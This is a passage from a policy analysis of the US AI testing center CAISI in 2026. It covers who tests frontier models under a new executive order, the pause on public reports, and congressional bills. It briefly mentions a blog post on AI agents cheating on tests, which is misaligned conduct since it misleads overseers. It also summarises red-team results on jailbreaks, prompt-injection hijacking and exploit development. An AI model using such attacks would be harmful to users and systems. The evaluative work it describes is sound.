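| Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | "AI" became "SI"; "NIST staff" replaced the Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organizations as partners on standards |
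| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks | "AI" became "SI" |
| Lead assessments of what American and adversary systems can do, of foreign adoption and of international competition | "AI" became "SI" |
| Lead assessments of security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | "AI" became "SI" |
| Coordinate test methods and evaluations with other departments, OSTP and the intelligence agencies | None |
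| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and promote American dominance of international standards | "AI" became "SI"; "NIST staff" replaced the Information Technology Laboratory |

The Information Technology Laboratory lost its named role in two places. Its employees are NIST staff, so the new wording does not exclude them, but the NIST director can now more easily pick people from elsewhere in the institute. The 2025 announcement also said the center would work regularly with the laboratory and the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the November page does not. Nobody seems to have explained these changes, which look more like routine editing than a reassignment of work.

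Commerce had given the center the lead on "unclassified" evaluations of national security risks, and that limit became more important in 2026. It left classified evaluations open to others, so a classified NSA test doesn't intrude on that duty. But the center is also supposed to lead assessments of what American systems can do, and that duty isn't limited to unclassified work. Hacking is one of those capabilities, so both agencies could claim the job of measuring it.

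### The center's position in May 2026

A month before the order, the center seemed to be the government's lead tester, with agreements with five of the leading American developers. In early May the Commerce Department announced new voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let the center evaluate models before and after public release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Commerce had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan.

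The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that developers also supplied versions with reduced safeguards. These versions matter because a public model may refuse to write attack code, which shows testers its safeguards but not its abilities. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, so in practice the center was not limited to unclassified work. A Miami Herald report described it as the government's main hub for testing AI models.

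Other parts of the administration were already making different plans. Around the end of April, the National Cyber Director's office met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model whose unusually strong hacking skills had alarmed officials that spring. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cited two sources who said the office was also considering a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing for AI used by federal, state and local governments.

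The Washington Post reported in May that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited that report and added that the NSA might handle classified testing under a coming order. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" to deny the intelligence agencies early access to models that could be used for hacking, but he also wanted Commerce to have a role.

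Commerce may have timed the announcement of its agreements to strengthen its claim to the testing work. The timing could also be a coincidence, since agreements with three large companies take a while to negotiate.

### What the order assigns, and to whom

In Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump gave the work on frontier models to three officials: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified benchmarking process, meaning standard tests of how well AI models can hack. They also had to design the voluntary framework that developers would use to submit models.

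The three lead agencies had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), Kratsios as the President's science adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST). Commerce had no other role in this section of the order, and the lead agencies could ignore its views. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) overstates NIST's role by listing it among the agencies that would establish the evaluation process.

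Commerce has even less say in the next step, which is setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets it after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the director of CISA and Pentagon officials. Neither Commerce nor NIST is on that list. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body like NIST.

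The wording does not make entirely clear who applies the threshold to a particular model. Read strictly, the sentence lets the NSA director set only the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interpreted it as letting the director apply the threshold to each model as well. That reading is more practical, because the NSA will presumably have the test results.

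Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The government's access can last up to 30 days, though an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. Under the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to the other trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as coming before its public release. If those partners use the model for a month, the government could see it two months before the public does.

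The order also leaves unclear who decides what developers learn about their own results. The lead agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not specify who judges what is appropriate. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read this as a decision for the NSA director (Budd 2026).

Only part of the process is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company can decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the "covered" label, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The company also cannot see or contest the benchmark used to assign the label. These limits matter less for an unreleased model, since the NSA can hardly test a model it cannot use. Once the model is on sale, however, the NSA can test it as any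 other customer could.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a related directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI, and this work could include joint testing. They were to consult Kratsios. The service's summary of the memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department.

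Commerce was in a poor position to use even the limited role the order gave it. Raman took his oath as NIST director almost halfway through the 60-day period, and Fall left the center before the period ended.

### One new model in two channels

Suppose an American company has almost finished a closed model, one whose parameters it does not release. In the company's tests, the model finds unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and turns them into a working attack, much like the model in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

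The company has an agreement with the center, so it supplies a version of its model with reduced safeguards. The center's testers measure how well the model can hack and whether it would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They discuss the results with the company and perhaps with other agencies. The company can then fix any problems or decide they are not serious, and it can release the model when it likes.

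Under the order, the company also asks the government whether the model is covered. The NSA runs its classified tests and compares the results with a threshold that the company may never have seen. If the model is covered, the company can offer it for the 30-day review. People briefed on the framework told Isenstadt and Curi that the government would keep such models in high-security environments and log in detail who used them. Officials from several offices would take part. The company and the government would also pick trusted partners, such as a bank and a power company, which could use the model to find security flaws in their own systems before criminals obtained it.

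The two channels duplicate each other in the hacking tests. Two groups of government testers ask the same company for early access to the same model, under separate confidentiality terms, to answer nearly the same question. The center could find the model no better at hacking than its predecessor while the NSA puts it over the threshold. The order contains no procedure for resolving such a disagreement, but only the NSA's result would make the model a covered one.

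The center can also test for risks that the order doesn't cover. The order's benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, so it would apparently not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. The center could still test that model's ability to design pathogens. The division may be less clear in practice, because sources told Isenstadt and Curi that the framework defines covered models by "national security risks" without clearly defining them.

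The White House excluded open-weight models from the framework, including those a company has planned but not yet released. The strongest Chinese models are open-weight. The center can still test open-weight models, and no other agency seems to have taken over that work.

The channels may also differ in timing. Under the framework, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The center's agreements include joint research, which can start earlier. Testing later shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves the company less time to fix what the testers find.

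The order gives the center no right to help write the classified tests, set the threshold or choose trusted partners. The lead agencies may still consult NIST or invite the center to take part, because the order also calls for coordination with other agencies "as appropriate". The center could therefore be doing a good deal of this work out of public view.

### The argument over who should test

The Wall Street Journal reported in June, citing people familiar with the matter, that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed this. The Journal also reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" with many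 agencies contributing.

The officials had a good point about cyber testing. The center had tested unreleased models for hacking ability, with the developers' cooperation, and could work in classified settings. But it had never set a threshold for the whole government or decided which companies should get a model early. Trump could have given these new jobs to the center, which already had agreements with the five developers. The week before the Journal's report, OpenAI had called for a stronger center.

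There are good reasons to have the NSA do the cyber testing. The agency breaks into foreign networks and defends the government's own, so it can better judge whether a model's hacking skills would be a real advance for an attacker. Its best tests might use software flaws that nobody else knows about, and publishing those tests would help attackers. Keeping the tests secret also prevents developers from training their models to pass them. The center would struggle to build similar expertise on its small budget.

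Budd made a similar case in his letter, praising the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and warning that foreign states could steal American models or tamper with them. But he wanted the NSA to work with the center, whose staff he described as a trusted resource for leading American developers. Himes also wanted both involved, so at least one prominent member of each party thought the NSA could have a role without sidelining Commerce.

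The NSA also has its own interests. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models". Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a version inside a government system, or using it to test the security of classified networks. It also cited a New York Times report that the agency was already using versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that wants to use a powerful hacking tool may not judge impartially when others should have it. The center lacks this conflict because it has no hacking operations, although its superiors at Commerce want American AI companies to do well.

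The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised a more technical objection in October. In it, Mingyan Liu argued that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. Liu proposed that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which are not yet public, but the independent assessors would still come from outside the Commerce Department.

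The rivalry was partly about personalities and territory. The Journal called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross, but by mid-June the two were fighting each other. According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Although the center had lost ground, Lutnick, the Secretary responsible for it, had regained influence through the export controls on Anthropic, which are unrelated to its testing.

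The White House still seems to have wanted the center's staff, based on the October plan that Reuters relayed and the November report of an informal reporting line, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also carried.

### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration named Gold Eagle. AI models can now find flaws much faster than companies can fix them, and several people may report the same flaw. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep organizations from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, and get the most dangerous flaws patched first.

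Trump put the Treasury in charge, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. He did not mention Commerce in this part of the order. When the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle in July, it credited the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and the Department of War, and quoted all three secretaries and Cairncross. Morris noted in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the center was not among the participating agencies.

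This omission is not strong evidence of a demotion, because Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, while the center tests AI models. The center could help by identifying which models are good at finding flaws, but it does not have the staff to check thousands of reports. NIST's absence is more surprising, since it maintains the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalog of known software flaws.

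By September, Gold Eagle was collecting reports of flaws found with AI, checking them and removing duplicates. It passed the results through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used, as the law firm Wiley explained in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Companies were to keep reporting other flaws through the existing system. Funding could be a problem because the order relies on existing funds and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

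### How much of the order was in effect by December 2026

The government carried out the order's cyber defense parts fastest. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, as already operating when the White House announced it. CISA also issued a binding directive under the order, telling civilian agencies to start by fixing the flaws attackers were most likely to exploit.

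Progress on testing frontier models is much harder to see. A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not say what was in the framework or when companies would start using it. The quoted statement did not mention the classified benchmarks, so those may have taken longer.

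Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies met White House staff on August 4 and agreed to the arrangement. The administration decided not to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Companies that had not been invited did not know whether the rules would apply to them. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

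The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models by September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, or by October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). There is no sign that it has done so since. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing for places in the trusted partner program without understanding how it worked.

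Some critics think the order took effect sooner and more forcefully than its text allows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system, citing the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, apparently at the government's request. Reddy also wrote in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order's system had shaped the release of two leading models. In August the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary in name only.

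The timing does not suggest that the order itself caused the June restrictions. The framework did not yet exist, and Lutnick restricted Anthropic through export controls, which he could have used without the order. But a company deciding whether to submit its next model would remember what happened to Fable, so the critics are probably right that declining feels risky. If so, the pressure to cooperate comes largely from the Commerce Secretary, while the NSA gets most of the benefit.

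It is still unclear how many models, if any, have gone through the new channel. Kosiba's remarks in August did not establish that the program was fully running, and neither the NSA nor the White House appears to have published a list of covered models since then. Isenstadt and Curi's sources said the reviewers would come from various parts of the administration, which could include the center, but no public account confirms that the center's staff have taken part.

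## How the center's findings are published and what was stopped

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. The center published two more assessments in July, both of Chinese models, and then apparently none before November 8, when the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. Some accounts overstate what was lost because they wrongly assume that the center used to publish most of its tests.

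### How NIST clears a report

A research paper by NIST staff normally goes through an internal editorial review. According to NIST, about five people read it: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of an Editorial Review Board. The board's chair then does a quick final check. Authors may not send a manuscript to a journal until it is approved. The boards report to the NIST director. NIST has revised its review policy at least once, so these details may have changed.

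It is unclear whether the center's model assessments go through this review. They are more like product tests than journal papers, and the center released one in July nine days after completing it, which would be quick for five reviewers but not impossible.

The Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST, has its own rules in an administrative order, *Public Communications* (2008), which was still in force in August 2026. The order divides what employees tell the public about their work into two categories.

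| | Fundamental research communication | Official communication |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Research results of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish, with no classified, proprietary or legally restricted information | Other public statements that employees make as part of their jobs, including every news release |
| Who approves it | The head of NIST or a delegate | The head of NIST or a delegate, plus a public affairs office if the statement is controversial or meant for the media |
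| Can officials refuse it on policy grounds? | No | The order contains no ban on this |
| Can the press office change the science? | No | No |

The employee's immediate supervisor decides which category applies, which could be hard for the center's work. An assessment of a Chinese open-weight model looks like research, since it contains no company secrets. But a document that also discusses policy loses the protection, and a comparison of American and Chinese AI comes close to discussing policy. An assessment of an unreleased American model would probably contain the developer's proprietary information, so it would have even less protection.

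Scientists can appeal in writing if NIST refuses to let them publish research, and they should get a ruling within two business days. If the head of NIST made the decision, the appeal goes to the Deputy Secretary of Commerce. The appeal process works best when someone has rejected a particular paper. Under a general pause, the staff might never submit their reports for approval, leaving no refusal to appeal. Since July, Raman has also been both the head of the center and the official who must approve its publications.

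### Which integrity rules apply

The most relevant rule is in NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), an internal order that forbids "censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression" of objective data and results. It lets political appointees set research priorities but not use that power to suppress findings. Under this rule, Lutnick could tell the center not to test a certain model, but he could not suppress the results of a finished test because he disliked them.

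The 2024 rule may no longer have been in force when the pause began. In May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14303 on "gold standard science", his administration's name for its research standards. According to USGS, the federal geological survey, the order put agencies back under the integrity policies they had on January 19, 2021, until they issued new ones. For NIST, that would be the 2019 version. NIST was updating its program in 2025, according to SPARC (2025), a nonprofit that promotes open access to research, but the new text does not seem to be public.

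Critics saw the 2025 order as a step backward for federal scientists. Barbati-Dajches (2026), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *A Not So Happy Anniversary* that the order had weakened integrity policies across the government.

The Commerce Department revised its own scientific integrity policy on August 19, 2026, ten weeks after the reported pause, and issued a separate order on gold standard science the same day. The revised policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), deals mainly with fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and appears to have no equivalent of NIST's ban on delay and suppression. Leaving out results counts as falsification if it makes the research record inaccurate, but that fits a misleading report better than one that is never published. An employee could still argue that withholding a report breaches the policy's general principle of transparency.

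Complaints could also be made only against Commerce employees and political appointees, because the policy doesn't cover White House officials. A scientist could therefore accuse a Commerce manager of suppressing a report, but not Cairncross, even if he had told the manager to do it.

### The June instruction

The Wall Street Journal reported the pause on June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and the center was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The Journal relied on several people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). No written version of the instruction appears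 to be public.

The evidence that security was the reason is also weaker than it looks. Gizmodo relayed that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This describes the administration's mood, and no named official seems to have given it as the reason. The White House's reply, about a "whole-of-government effort", neither confirmed the pause nor mentioned security.

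Cairncross had no formal authority over the center, so someone at Commerce had to go along with the pause. It could have been Lutnick or Fall, then the center's director. Raman is less likely, because he had not yet taken his oath at NIST. If the Journal's account is right, the pause is better evidence of White House control than the later reports about who the center's staff answered to, because it was a decision about the center's work.

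A pause in publication during implementation should have ended when implementation did. The White House regarded its framework for testing new models as complete by August 1, but no one announced that the center could publish again. As far as the public record shows, its assessments ended around then.

### What the center published before and after June 9

The dates of the two DeepSeek evaluations come from a June letter by Senator Budd (2026). Blog posts and guidance are not in the list.

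- **September 30, 2025:** The center publishes an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reports security flaws in them.
- **May 1, 2026:** It publishes an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- **June 9:** The Journal reports the pause.
- **July 17:** The center releases its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it had completed on July 8.
- **Late July:** It publishes a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute.
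- **November 8:** The Associated Press reports that the center has stopped publishing its research.

The center appears to have published no assessments in the more than three months between its Kimi K3 assessment and the Associated Press story. In late November, NIST's page for the center still listed GLM-5.2 as its latest news. The center had apparently stopped publishing assessments of particular models, but it still had some other public output. The same page linked to a research blog post about AI agents that cheat on tests, and the center has also asked for comments on draft guidance.

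The story ABC News carried was therefore accurate about the situation in November, at least for model assessments. But readers would be wrong to take it to mean that nothing had come out since June.

### What the center found about GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long. The testers downloaded the model and ran it on the center's own cloud servers, so they did not depend on Z.ai's service. To check their setup, they also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests.

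They concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release in June 2026. Its overall ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking ability was close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The comparison uses a statistical scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise an even chance to about 91%.

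The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser flaws) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
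| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

ExploitBench consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 completed about a fifth of the possible attack steps, while Mythos Preview completed more than half.

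PortBench is useful because the center built it and has not published it, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on it. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench but by only 12 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. Tuning the model to public tests could explain the difference, but so could the different skills the two tests measure. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but the testers found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

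The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused when they had it develop attacks step by step in ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

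The model did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the 31 publicly known attacks the testers tried worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system also designed attacks specifically for the model, and these took longer to succeed than attacks on other open-weight models but less time than attacks on closed American ones. These safeguards matter less for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs a copy can remove its refusals.

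Someone seems to have changed the document after the testers finished it. It is dated July 8 but includes Z.ai's market value on July 17, the release date given in CAISI (2026). Updating a market value is harmless, and there is no evidence that anyone altered the results.

### What is known about the Kimi K3 assessment

The best-known finding about Kimi K3 is that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) attributes this finding to the two institutes. The center had found something similar about GLM-5.2 in the ExploitBench tasks. The Kimi K3 finding concerns what the model would attempt, and does not by itself establish how often it would succeed.

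The institutes called the assessment preliminary, but no final version seems to have appeared. Having a British partner may have helped to get the preliminary version published, because Cairncross could not order a British office to keep its results secret, though he could pressure an American one.

### Whether the pause covered only American models

Both assessments published after June 9 were of Chinese open-weight models, so the pause may have covered only American ones. That would fit the pause's stated purpose, because the White House left open-weight models out of the testing framework under the June order.

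No published account of the instruction seems to mention an exception for foreign models, which is evidence against this. Gizmodo described a pause on the center's model reviews in general. Cairncross or someone at Commerce could have approved the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments as individual exceptions, or the center might have interpreted the pause less strictly than reporters did.

The GLM-5.2 assessment is also hard to reconcile with a strict ban on publishing results about American models. It includes a detailed table with scores for three of them, including Mythos Preview. The testers ran all three with some safeguards switched off to measure their full hacking ability. It seems unlikely that officials would have allowed the table to be published if they wanted to keep those abilities secret.

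A pause limited to American models would have changed little that the public could see. In 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, the center published separate reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had tested with its British counterpart. Since it was renamed in 2025, it seems to have published assessments mostly of Chinese models, with American ones as a comparison.

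The center probably had more freedom to write about Chinese models than American ones in June and July, but its assessments of Chinese models also ended. Officials may have widened the pause, or the center may have lost the people who wrote the assessments. The public evidence does not favor either explanation.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

News stories about the pause often mention that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. The figure comes from NIST's May 5 announcement of the new testing agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

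Some writers mistook the number of evaluations the center had done for the number it had published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credited the center with a "public track record" of more than forty evaluations, but the center had published only a small part of this work.

Most of the center's findings were secret, or at least unpublished, even before Cairncross got involved. They went to the developers and to other parts of the government, partly through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group the center convenes of experts from several agencies. The pause threatened a few public reports, but these were almost the only way for outsiders to see what the center's testers could do.

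### The missing results on censorship and propaganda

The center has also narrowed what it publishes about Chinese models. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told it to study whether leading Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In September 2025, the center published its finding that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives about four times as often as the American comparison models.

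The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but has no section on content manipulation. Representative Khanna complained in August that the center had stopped publishing information on this topic in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, and cited press reports that linked the change to the lack of a permanent director.

The vacancy cannot explain the omission from the GLM-5.2 assessment, because the testers completed it on July 8, while Fall was still in charge. The security argument does little to explain it either, because a table of how often a chatbot repeats party slogans would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack.

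The censorship tests may be missing for more ordinary reasons. The center is small, and its staff may have decided that hacking tests were more urgent than political ones, especially after the alarm over Mythos. They might also have run the censorship tests and left out the results. Or somebody may have told them to avoid a subject that could annoy Beijing, although there is no public evidence of this.

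The center's formal duties still include assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems, but do not specifically require it to publish the results, so it can keep the task without reporting publicly on it.

### The announcement that disappeared

The announcement of the three new testing agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within six days. Rozen (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the link led to an error page on May 11 and later redirected to the center's website. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained the change.

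The removal came four weeks before the Journal reported the pause, so the pause did not cause it, but both may have had the same cause. Commerce and the intelligence agencies were arguing in May about who should test models, and an announcement that showed Commerce in charge could have irritated the agencies. Whoever runs the website may also have made a mistake, and the later redirect could have been an attempt to fix it.

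Deleting the page removed an official statement of what the companies had agreed to. It did not cancel the agreements, and the details were still available in news stories. Outsiders lost less from this than from the end of the assessments.

### The argument over secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for closed models that the developer has not yet released. If the center found a jailbreak that made such a model write working attack code, publishing it before the developer fixed it would help criminals. Companies also give the center access voluntarily, and they might stop if it publicly ranked their unfinished products.

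Officials may have had another reason to pause publication in June, when the NSA was starting to set its secret threshold for covered models. If the center published hacking scores for a dozen models, anyone who later learned which ones the NSA had labeled as covered could work out roughly where the threshold was. That risk would justify a short pause while the two agencies agreed on what to publish, but none of the reports gives it as the reason.

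These arguments are much weaker for open-weight models. A criminal group can download GLM-5.2, remove its refusals and test how well it hacks, while a hospital considering the same model probably has nobody who could run such a test. Keeping the results secret therefore hurts the hospital more than the criminals.

Without the center's tests, buyers would often have only the developer's claims to rely on, and sometimes the developer makes none. Z.ai published no results on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, but the center did. Z.ai made a claim about the model's coding ability, but the center's private test gave buyers a reason to doubt it.

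When findings go unpublished, researchers lose the methods as well as the scores. The GLM-5.2 assessment explains how the testers set up each model and warns that leaving out Z.ai's recommended prompt lowered the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. Such details help other testers avoid unfair comparisons. Budd argued more broadly in his June letter that open findings help future researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the security risks were real and asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible".

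American developers also lose evidence that could help them sell abroad, which is odd given the administration's aims. The July tables showed their best models well ahead of the leading Chinese open-weight model at hacking and software work. Such findings are more persuasive to foreign customers when they come from a government laboratory than from a company's advertising.

Publication is also the easiest way to check on the center. Some critics worry that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, according to the Associated Press story. If the center publishes its methods and scores, other laboratories can repeat at least some of the tests and notice if the results look wrong, which they cannot do when only government officials have seen the report.

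The center had already found a reasonable compromise in the GLM-5.2 assessment, which published scores and described the methods but withheld the center's private test questions and custom-built attacks. For closed models, the center could also delay publication, as security researchers often do when they give a company 90 days to fix a flaw. Nobody in the administration has publicly explained why that would not be enough.

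## What Congress controls and what it has asked

Congress decides how much money the center gets, and it can set by law what the center does and who runs it. In 2026 it gave the center a small budget and left its structure to the Commerce Department. Two members also wrote to the administration about the center, but no answer to either letter appears to be public.

### The budget

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). "Up to" normally sets a ceiling, so Commerce could have spent less without breaking the law. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about eight times as much, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. That would be roughly $80 million a year.

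Fiscal 2027 began on October 1. Congress does not seem to have announced a new funding figure for the center, and the Associated Press was still citing $10 million in November, so funding probably stayed at about last year's level.

Cuts elsewhere in NIST could also hurt the center, because it shares staff and expertise with the rest of the institute. At a House hearing in January, Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, complained that the fiscal 2026 budget cut $325 million and 500 laboratory jobs from NIST (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). She was apparently describing the administration's proposal, because NIST still gets more than $1 billion. The proposed cut was more than thirty times the center's allocation.

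Congress can also attach conditions to the money. For example, it could bar Commerce from paying center staff who take instructions from the White House, or require a public report on every Chinese model the center tests. The laws that fund Commerce have long required the department to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before it shifts money to reorganize or rename an office or relocate employees. The October plan to move three officials to the White House might have required such a notice, but none appears to be public.

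### No law creates the center

Congress has not formally authorized the center, as FedScoop pointed out in June. An appropriation only funds an office for a limited time, while an authorizing law sets out what the office is for, who runs it and what it must do. Without such a law, the center probably relies on NIST's general powers, including a section of the NIST Act that covers the institute's work on AI.

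Lutnick can therefore rename the center, rewrite its duties, replace its director, move it to another Commerce office or probably close it, all without a vote in Congress.

### The bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on research and technology, has been the most active member on this issue. At the January hearing, where Kratsios was the witness, Obernolte praised the center's report on DeepSeek and promised a bill to write the center into law. By the end of June, there were four proposals, and he had sponsored or cosponsored three of them.

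The exception was the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February. It lists 17 functions for the center, most of them closer to NIST's traditional standards work than to national-security testing. In April, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Their bill would put the NIST director "or appropriate designee" in charge of the center, which would have made Raman's double role a normal arrangement instead of a stopgap.

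The table compares the Senate bill with the two later House proposals.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | NIST | Commerce, without specifying NIST | NIST |
| Director | No separate post in the section on the center | The Secretary appoints | The Secretary appoints, acting through the head of NIST |
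| Money | No amount in that section | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 |
| Publication | The NIST director may release combined, anonymous data | The center must publish summaries of company audits | The center's director may publish evaluations |
| Expiry | None for the center | After three years | After five years |
| Last known step | Sent to committee, February 26 | Released for comment, June 4 | Committee approval, June 25 |

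The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have changed the center the most. It gives the center's director 27 duties, from comparing American and foreign AI to listing occupations that need more training. The director would also license private auditors of AI developers, review their findings and refer violations to the Attorney General. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents to the director, normally within 15 days. Violations of these reporting and transparency rules could cost up to $1 million a day. The center would still not approve models before release, but it would no longer be purely a voluntary testing office.

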